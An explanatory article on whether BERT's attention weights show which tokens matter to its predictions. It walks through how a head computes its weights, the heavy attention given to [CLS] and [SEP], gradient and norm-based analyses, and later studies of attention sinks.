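# BERT's attention weights as a measure of token importance

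## What an attention weight is and what token importance means

Researchers at Google introduced the language model BERT in 2018. It turns text into lists of numbers, which other software can use to classify the text, search through it or pick out the names in it. Unlike a chatbot, it does not write replies. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) reported record results on eleven language tasks. The model is old for its field but still heavily used. People downloaded BERT-base, the smaller of the two original versions, 90 million times in March 2025, according to *Seq vs Seq* (2025). *Bekko Embedding* (2026) attributes this continued use to models of this type being cheap to run and good for their size.

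BERT's attention weights are numbers that determine how strongly each word counts when the model updates its representation of another word. They are easy to extract and each word gets one, so people shade the words in a text by weight and take the darkest to be the ones that mattered. Researchers have disputed that reading since 2019. To judge it, you need to know how the model computes a weight and what "mattered" means.

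### BERT's structure and training

BERT works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of 30,000. The word "flightless" becomes "flight" and "less". Two special tokens carry no meaning of their own: [CLS], which starts every input, and [SEP], which follows each text segment. A question and a passage therefore become [CLS], question, [SEP], passage, [SEP]. In BERT-base, each token starts out as a vector, a list of 768 numbers, and 12 layers update all the vectors in turn. Each layer has 12 attention heads, which work in parallel to gather information from all the tokens. The model has 144 heads in total and 110 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

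BERT is trained in two stages. For the first, pre-training, Devlin and colleagues used 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia. A program picked 15% of the tokens at random, and BERT had to predict each one from the words on both sides of it. The program replaced 80% of the picked tokens with a mask token and 10% with a random token, and left the other 10% unchanged. If it picked the last word of "my dog is hairy", BERT would usually get "my dog is [MASK]", but sometimes "my dog is apple" or the original sentence. BERT also learned to predict, from the [CLS] vector, whether one stretch of text actually followed another.

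Next, in fine-tuning, a developer adds an output layer and trains the whole model further on labelled examples, such as film reviews marked positive or negative. The mask token appears in pre-training but not in fine-tuning, and Devlin and colleagues tried to reduce this mismatch with the random and unchanged tokens.

For classification, the output layer uses only the final vector of [CLS], so a word can change the predicted label only if information about it reaches [CLS] somewhere in the twelve layers. Only the attention heads move information between tokens, so their weights are a plausible place to look for a word's influence.

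### One attention head, step by step

BERT's layers follow the Transformer, a design from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*. Suppose a head is updating token i. It multiplies that token's vector by a learned matrix to get a *query*. From the vector of every token j in the input, i included, it computes a *key* and a *value* with two other learned matrices. In BERT-base these are lists of 64 numbers. The head then takes the dot product of the query with each key (multiply the lists entry by entry and add up the results) and divides it by the square root of 64, which keeps the scores from growing too large. The last step is the softmax function, which makes all the scores positive and scales them to sum to 1:

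αᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₗ exp(qᵢ · kₗ / √d)

Here d is the dimension of the query vector, and αᵢⱼ is the attention weight that the head gives to token j when it updates token i.

What the head produces is a weighted sum. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write it in a form that keeps the tokens apart:

yᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ), where f(x) = (xWⱽ + bⱽ)Wᴼ

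The part in parentheses is the value, computed with a matrix Wⱽ and a constant vector bⱽ. The matrix Wᴼ maps the value back to the full 768 numbers. The *transformed vector* f(x) is what the head would add to its output for a token whose weight was 1. A token's *contribution* is its weight multiplied by its transformed vector. The weight depends on both tokens, i and j, while the transformed vector depends only on j.

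In a small invented example, an attention head is updating [CLS] for the one-word film review "dull", which gives three tokens. Queries and keys have four numbers instead of 64, so the divisor is 2. The transformed vectors have two numbers. The query for [CLS] is (2, 1, 0, 1).

| Token | Key | Query · key | Divided by 2 | exp | Weight | f(x) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [CLS] | (0, 1, 3, −1) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.10 | (1, 2) | (0.10, 0.20) |
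| dull | (1, 0.2, 1, 0) | 2.2 | 1.1 | 3.00 | 0.30 | (4, −3) | (1.20, −0.90) |
| [SEP] | (1.5, 0.5, 0, 0.1) | 3.6 | 1.8 | 6.05 | 0.60 | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.36, 0.48) |

The exponentials add up to 10.05, and dividing each one by that total gives the corresponding weight. Adding the contributions gives the head's output for [CLS], (1.66, −0.22).

The layer then adds together the outputs of its 12 heads and adds the sum to the vector that [CLS] already had. Because of this second addition, called the *residual connection*, a head modifies a token's vector instead of replacing it. After a rescaling step called layer normalisation, a feed-forward network processes each token separately. It expands the token's vector from 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a nonlinear function and shrinks it to 768 again. Another residual connection and normalisation follow, and the result goes to the next layer.

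### From weights to a heat map

For a text of n tokens, one head produces n × n weights, a row of n for each token it updates. For 128 tokens, BERT-base produces about 2.4 million weights across all its heads. Anyone who draws a heat map has to choose among them or average them.

*A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (Vig, 2019) describes BertViz, a tool for visualizing attention weights. It shows the tokens in two columns and draws lines from the tokens on the left, which the head is updating, to the tokens on the right, from which the head gathers information. A thicker line means a larger weight, and the colour identifies the head. If the user selects a token, the tool also shades the tokens on the right by their weights, producing a heat map. Another view shows every head as a thumbnail in a grid, with one row per layer.

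Pictures of attention weights involve some editing. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) wanted weights between whole words, but about 8% of the words in their data were split into pieces. They added up the weights going to the pieces of a split word and averaged the weights coming from them, so that each row still summed to 1. In one published picture they left out the lines to [SEP] for clarity, although BERT gives a great deal of its attention to [SEP]. In *A Primer in BERTology*, a survey of some 150 studies of the model, Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky (2020) warn that attention pictures often show hand-picked examples and are not definitive evidence.

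Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, give the example of a hostile film review containing the phrase "what a waste of time". Their classifier, an older recurrent network rather than BERT, rated the review as almost certainly negative, and the heat map of its attention weights was darkest at "waste". A reader might conclude that "waste" was largely responsible for the rating. Jain and Wallace dispute this inference but describe it fairly, and people also draw it from BERT's weights.

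### Three meanings of importance

Clark and colleagues carefully describe an attention weight as governing how "important" the other tokens are when the model computes a new vector for the token being updated. Leaving out that last condition treats importance in one step as importance in general, and confuses at least three separate questions.

Token importance can mean how much a token affects *the output of a single head*. This meaning is the closest to what the weight measures, but the effect depends on both the weight and the size of the token's transformed vector. Kobayashi and colleagues point out that analyses based on weights alone ignore the vector's size and assume that a larger weight means a larger contribution. In the invented head above, [SEP] has twice the weight of "dull", but its contribution has length 0.6, while that of "dull" has length 1.5. A heat map of the weights would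 therefore put them in the wrong order.

A token's effect on *the final prediction* depends on more than its weight in one head. The model combines the head's output with those of 11 other heads and the old vector at the position being updated, and usually several more layers follow. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, add that the vectors a head receives may already contain information from other tokens. By the eighth layer, for example, the vector at the position of "dull" also contains information from other words, so a weight on that position is not a weight on "dull" alone. Conversely, information from a word that gets almost no weight from [CLS] in the last layer may have reached [CLS] in a much earlier layer or through a third token.

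The direct way to measure a token's effect on the prediction is to change the input and run the model again. In *leave-one-out* tests, a researcher deletes one token and records how much the output changes. A token's importance in this sense depends on how the researcher changes or removes it. Deleting "dull", masking it and replacing it with "long" may give different results.

Importance can also mean importance to a human reader. People have their own view of which words in a review carry its judgement, and their habits affect how they read a display of importance scores. In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023), Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues showed 100 laypeople sentences from Wikipedia with the words shaded by importance, and asked them to rate from 1 to 7 how important a given word had been "to the model". The ratings followed the shading, but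 word length and the shading of neighbouring words also affected them. In the experiment with random scores, a dark "New" could raise the rating of a moderately shaded "York", while an unrelated dark neighbour lowered a word's rating. The scores in this study were either random or came from a method other than attention, and Jacovi and colleagues offer the result only as proof that such distortion can happen. But attention maps use the same kind of shading, so even perfectly accurate scores could mislead people when displayed this way.

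### Faithful and plausible explanations

The literature on explaining models has standard terms for the difference between the last two meanings. An explanation is *plausible* if people find it convincing, and *faithful* if it matches what the model's output depends on. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers should never test one by measuring the other. They imagine a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the judge mistakes a plausible but unfaithful explanation for the program's real grounds, that may be worse than having no explanation.

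An explanation can also be useful without being accurate. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would do better at their task because they would learn to trust the answers with highlighted content words, even though none of the highlights would accurately describe how the model reached its answer.

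How plausible a map of BERT's attention looks is not evidence of what the label depended on. A map that is darkest on "dull" looks right even if the label did not depend on that word. If the darkest patch is on [SEP], the map looks absurd, but the model might really depend on the separator, and only an experiment on the model can rule that out. Bastings and Filippova note that most of the work on attention as explanation is aimed at a model developer, who wants to know what the model does and has little use for persuasion. They allow that attention may be useful to other people and for other goals.

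Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out, so a critic can always find a case where it fails. They call for measures of how faithful an explanation is.

### Faithfulness relative to a stated intervention

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), from the company Guide Labs, defines an explanation as faithful only with respect to a given model, a family of interventions (masking single tokens, for instance) and a tolerance. The explanation has to meet two conditions.

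*Agreement* means that the explanation's scores predict the effects of the interventions. The explanation alone must be enough to predict how much masking a given token will change the model's raw (pre-softmax) score for a label. That prediction must match the measured change to within the tolerance.

An attention weight is a token's share of one head's attention, so a weight of 0.6 does not predict how much the output would change if the token were removed. The weight is also never negative, so it does not show whether a word counts for or against the label. A weaker but fair test is whether the tokens with the largest weights are also the ones whose removal changes the output most.

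*Validity* is a property of the experiment, not the scores. It requires that the model was trained on the altered states that the intervention creates, or trained in a way designed to make it cope with them. Otherwise a large change in the output may show only that the input was strange. Bastings and Filippova had already raised this worry about tests that remove words, and it applies to models like BERT. In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) fine-tuned RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, in the ordinary way and then masked every token of the input. The model could use only the length of the text, so it should have done about as well as always guessing the most common label, but it did worse. When they masked random portions of the text in half of the fine-tuning examples, the model reached that baseline and lost no accuracy on intact text across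 16 datasets.

Ordinary fine-tuning may not always fail the condition. On one small set of yes-or-no questions, the ordinarily fine-tuned model seemed to handle masked text, perhaps because the fine-tuning was too short to erase what the model had learned about the mask token in pre-training. But validity needs checking for each model and each kind of change, including changes to the attention weights themselves, because overwriting a head's weights by hand may also put the model into a state that never arose in training.

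## Which tokens get BERT's attention, and whether the output depends on it

BERT gives much of its attention to tokens that carry no meaning. Clark and colleagues measured this attention in pre-trained BERT-base, without fine-tuning. They ran the model on 1,000 random Wikipedia segments of at most 128 tokens, with no words masked. Each segment consisted of two consecutive paragraphs, so each input had two [SEP] tokens. For each of the 144 heads, they calculated the average share of attention going to [CLS], to [SEP], and to periods and commas.

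### Counts in pre-trained BERT

In layers 6 to 10, more than half of all attention went to [SEP]. If attention had been spread evenly, the two [SEP] tokens in a 128-token input would have received about 1.6%. Heads in the early layers attended heavily to [CLS], and heads in the last layers to periods and commas. Many heads gave more than half of their attention to these tokens. A second version of BERT, which ignores capitalization, showed a similar pattern, so the pattern is probably not an accident of one training run.

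Clark and colleagues suggest that these tokens may stand out because almost every input contains them. [CLS] and [SEP] are in every input, and pre-training never masks them. Periods and commas are the most common tokens in the data apart from "the".

Four other heads, in layers 2, 4, 7 and 8, gave more than half of their attention to the previous token, and five, in layers 1, 2, 3 and 6, gave more than half to the next one. Some heads in the lower layers spread their attention widely, giving no token more than about a tenth, so their output is close to an average of the whole text.

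An attention heat map that averages all the heads in a middle layer will be darkest on the [SEP] tokens. Leaving them out makes the map easier to read, but also removes more than half of the attention in layers 6 to 10.

### Does [SEP] hold a summary?

[SEP] might receive so much attention because it collects information about its segment, which other tokens then read from it. If so, a large weight on [SEP] would be an indirect weight on the segment's words.

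Clark and colleagues doubt that [SEP] holds a summary of its segment. To build one, a head updating [SEP] would have to gather information from the whole segment, but such heads gave more than 90% of their attention to the two [SEP] tokens.

Their other reason comes from heads with a recognisable function. In head 8-10 (the tenth head of layer 8), direct objects attend to their verbs. For example, in "read the book", "book" attends to "read". For words that are not nouns, most of this head's attention goes to [SEP]. If [SEP] held a useful summary, it would be odd for the head to attend to it mainly when there is no direct object to link to a verb. They therefore speculate that attention to [SEP] is a *no-op*, a near-empty update that a head makes when its function does not apply.

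### The gradient test

If attention to [SEP] is a no-op, changing it should make little difference to what BERT predicts. Clark and colleagues tested this with gradients. They started from BERT's masked-word loss L, which is low when the model gives a high probability to the correct hidden word. For each attention weight αᵢⱼ they computed

|∂L/∂αᵢⱼ|

which is the rate at which the loss changes as that one weight changes, ignoring the direction. If the value is 0.2, raising the weight by 0.01 changes the loss by about 0.002. They then averaged these values for [SEP], for periods and commas, and for all other tokens.

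Attention to [SEP] becomes high in layer 5, and from that layer onwards the gradient of the loss with respect to this attention is very small. "What Does BERT Look At?" concludes that attending more or less to [SEP] "does not substantially change BERT's outputs". The gradient is small when the token's transformed vector is short or points in a direction that barely affects the loss.

This is good evidence that a large attention weight in BERT need not mean a large effect on the output. It is weaker evidence that attention to [SEP] does nothing, because a gradient describes only very small changes, with every other weight held fixed. The weights in a row have to sum to 1, so attention taken from [SEP] must go to other tokens. Suppose the invented head from the previous section, which gave 0.10 to [CLS], 0.30 to "dull" and 0.60 to [SEP], has a transformed vector of exactly zero for [SEP]. The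 gradient for the [SEP] weight is then zero too, and the head's output is (1.30, −0.70). If [SEP] is masked and the other two weights grow in proportion, they become 0.25 and 0.75. The output becomes (3.25, −1.75), which is two and a half times as long, so a token that contributes nothing itself can still control how much the other tokens contribute.

The result of the gradient test also depends on the loss. The masked-word loss depends only on the final vectors at the positions of the hidden words. In the last layer, the weights that a head uses to update [CLS] affect only the final vector of [CLS], so their gradient under this loss is zero for every token. The test therefore gives no information about these weights, which someone explaining a classifier's label is likely to display because the label is computed from that vector.

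The published values are also averages over many tokens. If attention to [SEP] mattered a great deal at a few positions and hardly at all elsewhere, the average would still be small.

Clark and colleagues "argue" in their introduction that [SEP] serves as a no-op, but when they discuss the evidence they only "speculate" that it might. Later papers often state the result more strongly. *DeformAr* (2025), a study of models that pick out names in text, cites them and describes attention that "defaults to [SEP]" as a known no-op pattern. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) calls both [CLS] and [SEP] "global semantic aggregators", which for [SEP] is close to the explanation Clark and colleagues rejected.

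### Attention after fine-tuning

Most people who use BERT's weights to explain a label are looking at a fine-tuned model. Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, fine-tuned BERT-base on seven tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of English language tests. The tasks included judging the sentiment of film reviews and deciding whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. Looking through the attention maps, they kept finding the same five patterns:

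- *vertical*: most tokens attend to the same few tokens, mainly [CLS] and [SEP], which shows up as vertical stripes
- *diagonal*: tokens attend to the previous or next token
- *vertical and diagonal*: a mixture of these two
- *block*: tokens attend to others in the same sentence, in tasks with two sentences
- *heterogeneous*: the map varies with the input and has no fixed shape

Kovaleva and colleagues labelled about 400 maps by hand, trained an image classifier on them, and used it to sort the maps from up to 1,000 examples per task. The classifier reached an F1 score of 0.86, where 1 would be perfect agreement with the hand labels. The share of maps classed as heterogeneous ranged from 32% on a paraphrase task to 61% on the Quora questions. They treat these figures as an upper bound on the share of heads that could be picking up linguistic structure beyond neighbouring words and separators,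 because a map that varies with the input may still have nothing to do with grammar or meaning.

They had expected some of the vertical stripes to fall on words that matter for the task, so they measured attention to nouns, verbs, pronouns, subjects, objects and negation words. Fine-tuning increased attention to some of these. On a question-answering task, for example, some heads gave more attention to words like "not". But these weights were negligible compared with those on [CLS] and [SEP], and the stripes fell almost entirely on these two special tokens. On every task, [CLS] again received more attention in early layers and [SEP] in later ones.

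Kovaleva and colleagues also looked at what [CLS] attends to in the last layer, just before the model computes its label. It attended most to [SEP] on four of the seven tasks, including film reviews, and to punctuation on the other three. So a heat map of these weights would usually be darkest on a token that no reader would call evidence for the label.

Even the largest weight may not be very large, because attention from [CLS] in the last layer of pre-trained BERT is broad. Clark and colleagues measured its entropy, which rises as attention spreads out, at 3.89 nats, equivalent to an even spread over about 49 tokens. They connect this with pre-training, in which the final [CLS] vector has to represent the whole input for next-sentence prediction. Fine-tuning may narrow this attention, since Kovaleva and colleagues found that it changed the attention maps most in the last two layers on six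 of the seven tasks.

Fine-tuning can shift attention either towards [SEP] or away from it. *DeformAr* compares attention maps before and after fine-tuning in English and Arabic models. In some cases, most tokens attended to [SEP] only after fine-tuning. In others, a head that had concentrated on [SEP] spread its attention over other tokens after fine-tuning, and this change was more noticeable in English.

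### BERT trained on program code

The preference for special tokens may depend on the training text. Sharma and Fard (2022), in *An Exploratory Study on Code Attention in BERT*, trained a BERT-base model from scratch on Java code with the comments removed. They used the same pre-training tasks as the English model so that they could compare the two. Average attention to [CLS] and [SEP] ranged from 0 to 0.10 across the heads, compared with 0 to 0.6 in the English model.

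Their method of counting explains part of this gap for [SEP] and none of it for [CLS]. They divided the attention going to each special token by the number of times that token occurs, whereas Clark and colleagues added together the attention going to the two [SEP] tokens. The division halves the figure for [SEP], which occurs twice per input, but doesn't change the figure for [CLS], which occurs once. An English head that gave 0.6 to the two [SEP] tokens would then score 0.3, still three times the highest value for Java.

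It is unclear what explains the rest. The Java model learned from about 165,000 records, a tiny amount compared with the 3.3 billion words used for English BERT. Java code is also full of semicolons and braces, which might serve the same function as [SEP] in English. In the last layer of the Java model, these code separators received more attention than any other token type, much as periods and commas attract attention in the later layers of the English model.

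Sharma and Fard also argue that names in the code, such as class and variable names, matter more to the model than [CLS]. Names received 30% to 45% of attention in most layers. That must be the total for all the names in an input, because four names at 30% each would exceed 100%. So they are comparing a large group of tokens with a single one, and names and separators are the most common tokens in code anyway.

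They also conclude from the low attention to [CLS] that its vector cannot capture the code sequence well. But attention *to* [CLS] measures how much other tokens take from it. How much [CLS] has gathered depends on the attention *from* [CLS] to the code. They found that replacing the [CLS] vector with a weighted sum of the vectors for names improved the detection of duplicate code by up to 4%. This shows that the vectors for names are useful for that task, but not that the attention weights measured their importance, since a sum over many tokens can hold more information than one token's vector whatever the weights are.

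### Newer encoders

Other measurements on BERT and similar models broadly agree with the 2019 counts. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2025), in *What are you sinking?*, report that attention in BERT-base concentrates on [CLS] in the early layers and on [SEP] from the middle layers on. They report a similar shift from the start-of-text token to the end-of-text token in XLM-RoBERTa-large, a bigger multilingual model. *JTCSE* (2025), a paper on sentence embeddings, describes the deeper layers of BERT-like models as focusing on [SEP] or the final punctuation mark instead of [CLS]. *Self-attention vector output similarities reveal how machines pay attention* (2025) also finds that BERT's final layers focus on sentence separators.

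These models all follow BERT's original design closely. ModernBERT, released in 2024, changes more of the design, and in two thirds of its layers a token can attend only to tokens within 64 positions of it. *Deneb-Vritra* (Khan, P and Shaik, 2026) studied Laya, a model built on ModernBERT-large that answers multiple-choice questions about a text. Each answer option has a name and a description, with a [MASK] token in front as a marker. The model computes the option's score from the vector at its marker, just as a BERT classifier uses the vector at [CLS].

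In a fine-tuned version of Laya, 5.8% of the markers' attention went to the closing separator, averaged over all heads and layers. Inputs averaged 101 tokens, so this is about six times what the separator would get if attention were spread evenly, but far less than half. Another 29% went to the markers themselves, 25% to the question and 17% to the text. These figures can't be compared directly with those of Clark and colleagues, who counted attention from every token and reported each layer separately. There is also no separate figure for [CLS].

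Khan and colleagues then tested whether the answers depended on this attention. In all 28 layers, they blocked the markers from attending to the text and the closing separator, which had received 23% of the markers' attention. Accuracy stayed at 90.3%. The model still needs the text to answer, but information about the text can reach a marker through the tokens of the answer options.

A marker's attention to its own option's name, including the colon after it, averages only about 8%, but it affected the model's choice much more than the larger share did. To test whether the model followed names or descriptions, the researchers moved each option's name onto another option's description. The model chose the option with the right name and the wrong description 67% of the time. Blocking the marker's attention to the name in every layer cut this to 4%, while blocking attention to the text and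 closing separator cut it only to 64%.

They also checked directly whether attention predicts effect. They divided the network into 13 overlapping groups of four layers. In groups where markers gave more attention to their own names, blocking that attention tended to have more effect, with a rank correlation of 0.73 (1 would mean identical rankings). Across the 448 individual heads, the correlation between a head's attention to names and the effect of disabling that head was 0.01. The head that gave the most attention to names, 75%, was not among the 20 whose removal most reduced the model's reliance on names. The head with the second-largest effect gave names almost no attention.

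In this model, attention was a fair guide to which layers mattered, but it did not indicate which heads mattered. Khan and colleagues call the result for layers only suggestive because the groups overlap. The questions were synthetic, and blocking attention puts the model into states that never arose in training. Several heads also have similar functions, so removing one may change the output little even if that head normally contributes to it.

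Some newer language models, called *diffusion language models*, generate text by filling in masked tokens over several steps. Like BERT, they let each token attend to others on both sides. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models* (2025) examines three of these models and finds *attention sinks*, tokens that draw large weights regardless of their meaning. The sinks can appear in the middle or near the end of the text, and some move from one step to the next. According to *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026), blocking attention to the strongest sinks in such models causes only minor drops in performance, whereas removing sinks can severely damage models that generate text one word at a time.

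### Heads that follow grammar

BERT's weights may still carry information. Clark and colleagues tested whether single heads pick out grammatical relations, using *Wall Street Journal* articles in which linguists had marked how the words depend on each other. They trained nothing for this test. For each word, they took the other word that got the most attention from a given head and checked whether it matched the linguists' markings.

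Head 8-10 linked direct objects to their verbs with 86.8% accuracy. The best simple rule, always choosing the word two places to the left, managed 40.0%. Other heads did well on other relations:

| Relation | Head | Accuracy | Best fixed-position rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct object and verb ("read the *book*") | 8-10 | 86.8% | 40.0% |
| Determiner and noun ("*the* book") | 8-11 | 94.3% | 51.7% |
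| Preposition and its object ("on the *table*") | 9-6 | 76.3% | 34.6% |
| Passive auxiliary and verb ("*was* sold") | 4-10 | 82.5% | 40.5% |
| Noun modifying another noun ("*stock* market") | 4-10 | 70.4% | 70.2% |

These are the best of 144 heads for each relation, so the scores are somewhat inflated. But chance is unlikely to explain gaps of 40 points on a newspaper corpus, and BERT's pre-training included no grammar labels. Another head, 5-4, found an earlier mention of the same person or thing 65% of the time, close to the 69% achieved by a system of hand-written rules.

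However, some heads barely beat always choosing a fixed position, as the last row of the table shows. No single head did well on grammar as a whole. The best found the right word 34.5% of the time, compared with 26.3% for always choosing the next word to the right. Clark and colleagues say explicitly that they would not credit individual heads with capturing dependency structure as a whole. *Derivational Probing* (2025) cites such results as evidence that language models capture grammatical dependencies in their attention weights, which is fair for particular heads and relations. Clark and colleagues also ignored [CLS] and [SEP] when choosing the most-attended word, although this made little difference to accuracy for most heads.

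A head that follows grammar may also be irrelevant to a given task. Kovaleva and colleagues looked for heads that connect a word with the participants in the situation it describes, as "agitated" is connected with "he" in "He was becoming agitated". Using 473 short sentences annotated by linguists, they found two such heads among the 144 in pre-trained BERT. Disabling either one in the fine-tuned models did not reduce accuracy on any of the tasks.

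## How a large weight can contribute little

[SEP] receives more than half of all attention in BERT's middle layers, and yet Clark and colleagues found that small changes to this attention barely affect the model's loss. Kobayashi and colleagues explain this with the sum that each head computes, yᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ). Multiplying a vector by a positive number multiplies its length by the same number, so the length of token j's contribution is

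‖αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)‖ = αᵢⱼ ‖f(xⱼ)‖

The double bars stand for length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A token with a weight of 0.5 contributes a vector of length 5 if its transformed vector has length 10, but only 0.05 if its transformed vector has length 0.1. Ranking tokens by weight matches ranking them by contribution length only if all the transformed vectors are about equally long.

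BERT's design does not require the transformed vectors to be equally long. The weights and the vectors come from separate learned matrices, so a head can learn to give a token a large weight and a transformed vector close to zero. Kobayashi and colleagues call their method *norm-based analysis*, "norm" being the mathematical term for length.

### What the gradient test measures

The same sum shows what determined the gradients that Clark and colleagues measured. Suppose one weight αᵢⱼ grows by a small amount δ while all the others stay fixed. The head's output then changes by δ f(xⱼ). Write gᵢ for the gradient of the loss with respect to the head's output, a vector that records how fast the loss changes as each entry of yᵢ changes. The loss changes by about δ times the dot product of gᵢ and f(xⱼ), so

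∂L/∂αᵢⱼ = gᵢ · f(xⱼ)

*Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) derives the same formula with the value vector in place of f(x). A dot product can never exceed the product of the two lengths:

|∂L/∂αᵢⱼ| ≤ ‖gᵢ‖ ‖f(xⱼ)‖

If gᵢ has length 1 and the transformed vector of [SEP] has length 0.02, the gradient for the weight on [SEP] is at most 0.02. A short transformed vector therefore makes the gradient small, unless the loss is extremely sensitive to that head's output.

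The formula does not include the weight, so for given vectors gᵢ and f(xⱼ), the gradient is the same whether the weight is 0.9 or 0.001. The gradient test therefore measures something different from what a heat map displays. Multiplying the gradient by the weight gives gᵢ · αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ), which estimates how much the token's whole contribution affects the loss.

The vector gᵢ is also the same for every token in a row of weights. If [SEP] has a smaller gradient than a word in the same row, the difference must come from their transformed vectors. The [SEP] vector could be shorter, or it could be long but nearly perpendicular to gᵢ. The gradient test cannot distinguish these two cases, so the lengths must be measured separately.

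### Vector lengths in BERT

Kobayashi and colleagues measured the lengths of the transformed vectors in pre-trained BERT-base, using 992 Wikipedia sequences that Clark and colleagues had prepared, with an average length of 122 tokens. Within a typical head, the standard deviation of the vectors' lengths was 22% of their mean. Some heads varied much more. In head 2-4, the lengths ranged from 0.96 to 12.66, so one token could contribute about 13 times as much as another with the same weight.

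Most of this variation comes from the head's matrices. The vectors that enter a head are fairly similar in length, with a standard deviation of 12% of the mean, probably because of the normalisation at the end of the previous layer. Each head examined then stretches vectors in some directions at least 1.8 times as much as in the least stretched direction.

They then compared weights with lengths for each type of token:

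| Token | Rank correlation between weight and length of f(x) |
|---|---|
| [SEP] | −0.69 |
| [CLS] | −0.34 |
| Commas and periods | −0.25 |
| All other tokens | −0.06 |

For [SEP], large weights tend to go with short vectors. For ordinary words, weight and vector length are almost unrelated, so a short vector does not usually offset a large weight. When Kobayashi and colleagues plotted contributions instead of weights, layer by layer, the large values for [CLS], [SEP] and punctuation mostly disappeared. They conclude that heads collect little information from [SEP] even when they give it large weights, which supports the no-op interpretation.

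The correlations cover all heads and layers together. When a head processes a text, the transformed vector of a given [SEP] is the same whichever token the head is updating, and only the weight changes. The correlation must therefore come from differences between heads, layers, texts or separators. A head-by-head plot shows that most of the heads that attend heavily to [SEP] have short vectors for it. An appendix describes the second quantity in the table as the length of the contribution instead of the length of f(x). If the appendix is right, the offsetting is even stronger, because the contribution of [SEP] would tend to shrink as its weight grew.

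The layer-by-layer plot may also exaggerate how much the ordinary tokens contribute. Kobayashi and colleagues added up the lengths of the contributions for each type of token, but the length of a sum of vectors can be much smaller than the sum of their lengths, because vectors that point in different directions partly cancel. A typical sequence has only two [SEP] tokens but around a hundred ordinary ones, so the ordinary tokens' contributions can cancel more.

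### Common words have short vectors

[SEP], [CLS], the period and the comma are all very common tokens, ranking 28th, 50th, 2nd and 3rd by frequency in a vocabulary of about 30,000. Kobayashi and colleagues suspected that BERT gives short vectors to common tokens in general, because a word like "of" rarely helps to predict a missing word. They averaged each token's attention weight and vector length over all 144 heads and compared both with its frequency rank.

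Word rarity had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the length of the transformed vector, so rarer words have clearly longer vectors, but its correlation with attention weight was only 0.06. Without the special tokens, periods and commas, the correlations were 0.69 for length and 0.28 for weight. Weights therefore favour rarer words slightly, but the heavy attention to a few very common tokens hides this in the full data. Common words are discounted mostly through their shorter vectors, which a heat map of weights doesn't show.

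### Do contributions pick out the right tokens?

A better measure of what enters a head's output should also be better at finding the relevant token, which can be tested when that token is known in advance. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* includes such a test on a German-to-English translation model, a Transformer but not BERT. People had marked which German and English words correspond. For each English word, Kobayashi and colleagues chose a German word, either by largest weight or by longest contribution, and counted the errors. In the best layer, the error rate averaged over five training runs was 29.8% with weights and 25.0% with contributions. Two standard word-alignment programs had error rates of 28.4% and 21.0%. The translation model also gave large weights to the marker at the end of the German sentence, but the marker's transformed vectors were short, like those of [SEP] in BERT.

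*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) reports a similar test on BERT, using sentences in which one word decides the grammar. For example, only "teenagers" determines whether the missing word in "Many teenagers were helping [MASK]" should be "themselves" or "herself". Pre-trained BERT predicted the correct word 96% of the time, so it must have used the deciding words. Yet the weights for updating [MASK] identified these words worse than random scores did. Random scores treat all tokens alike, whereas BERT's weights favour the special tokens. Multiplying each weight by the length of the transformed vector improved the results considerably, both before and after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned result is useful because Kobayashi and colleagues had measured only pre-trained BERT.

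Later models show the same mismatch between weight and contribution. In the models behind chatbots, which generate text one token at a time, the first token often draws most of the attention and is called an attention sink. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) finds that the sink's value vector is one-tenth to one-third as long as a typical one in LLaMA, Mistral and Gemma models. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) reports that in one group of models that process both images and text, the sinks among the image tokens take 29% to 77% of the attention within the image but supply only 3% to 16% of the length of the output.

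### Where the weight goes

As the earlier example of masking [SEP] showed, a token that contributes little can still matter. Take a head with only two tokens, [SEP] and a word, and let the vectors be single numbers. [SEP] has weight 0.9 and f = 0.02. The word has weight 0.1 and f = 2. The output is

0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.018 + 0.200 = 0.218

The word supplies 92% of the output with a tenth of the weight. What happens when a researcher removes the attention to [SEP] depends on what happens to the 0.9:

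| Change | Output |
|---|---|
| None | 0.218 |
| Remove [SEP] and leave the word's weight at 0.1 | 0.200 |
| Remove [SEP] and give its weight to the word | 2.0 |
| Move the weight to a second [SEP], also with f = 0.02 | 0.218 |

Removing the weight on [SEP] lowers the output by 8%, but giving that weight to the word makes the output nine times as large. The large weight on [SEP] matters here because it leaves little weight for the word. In general, moving an amount δ of weight from token a to token b changes the output by δ(f(b) − f(a)). Moving weight between two tokens with short vectors barely changes the output, while moving it to a token with a long vector can change the output a great deal.

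If the remaining weights grow in proportion, as they do when a researcher masks a token before the softmax, the new output is

(y − αf) / (1 − α)

where α and f belong to the removed token. If f = 0, removing a token with a weight of 0.9 in this way makes the head's output ten times as long.

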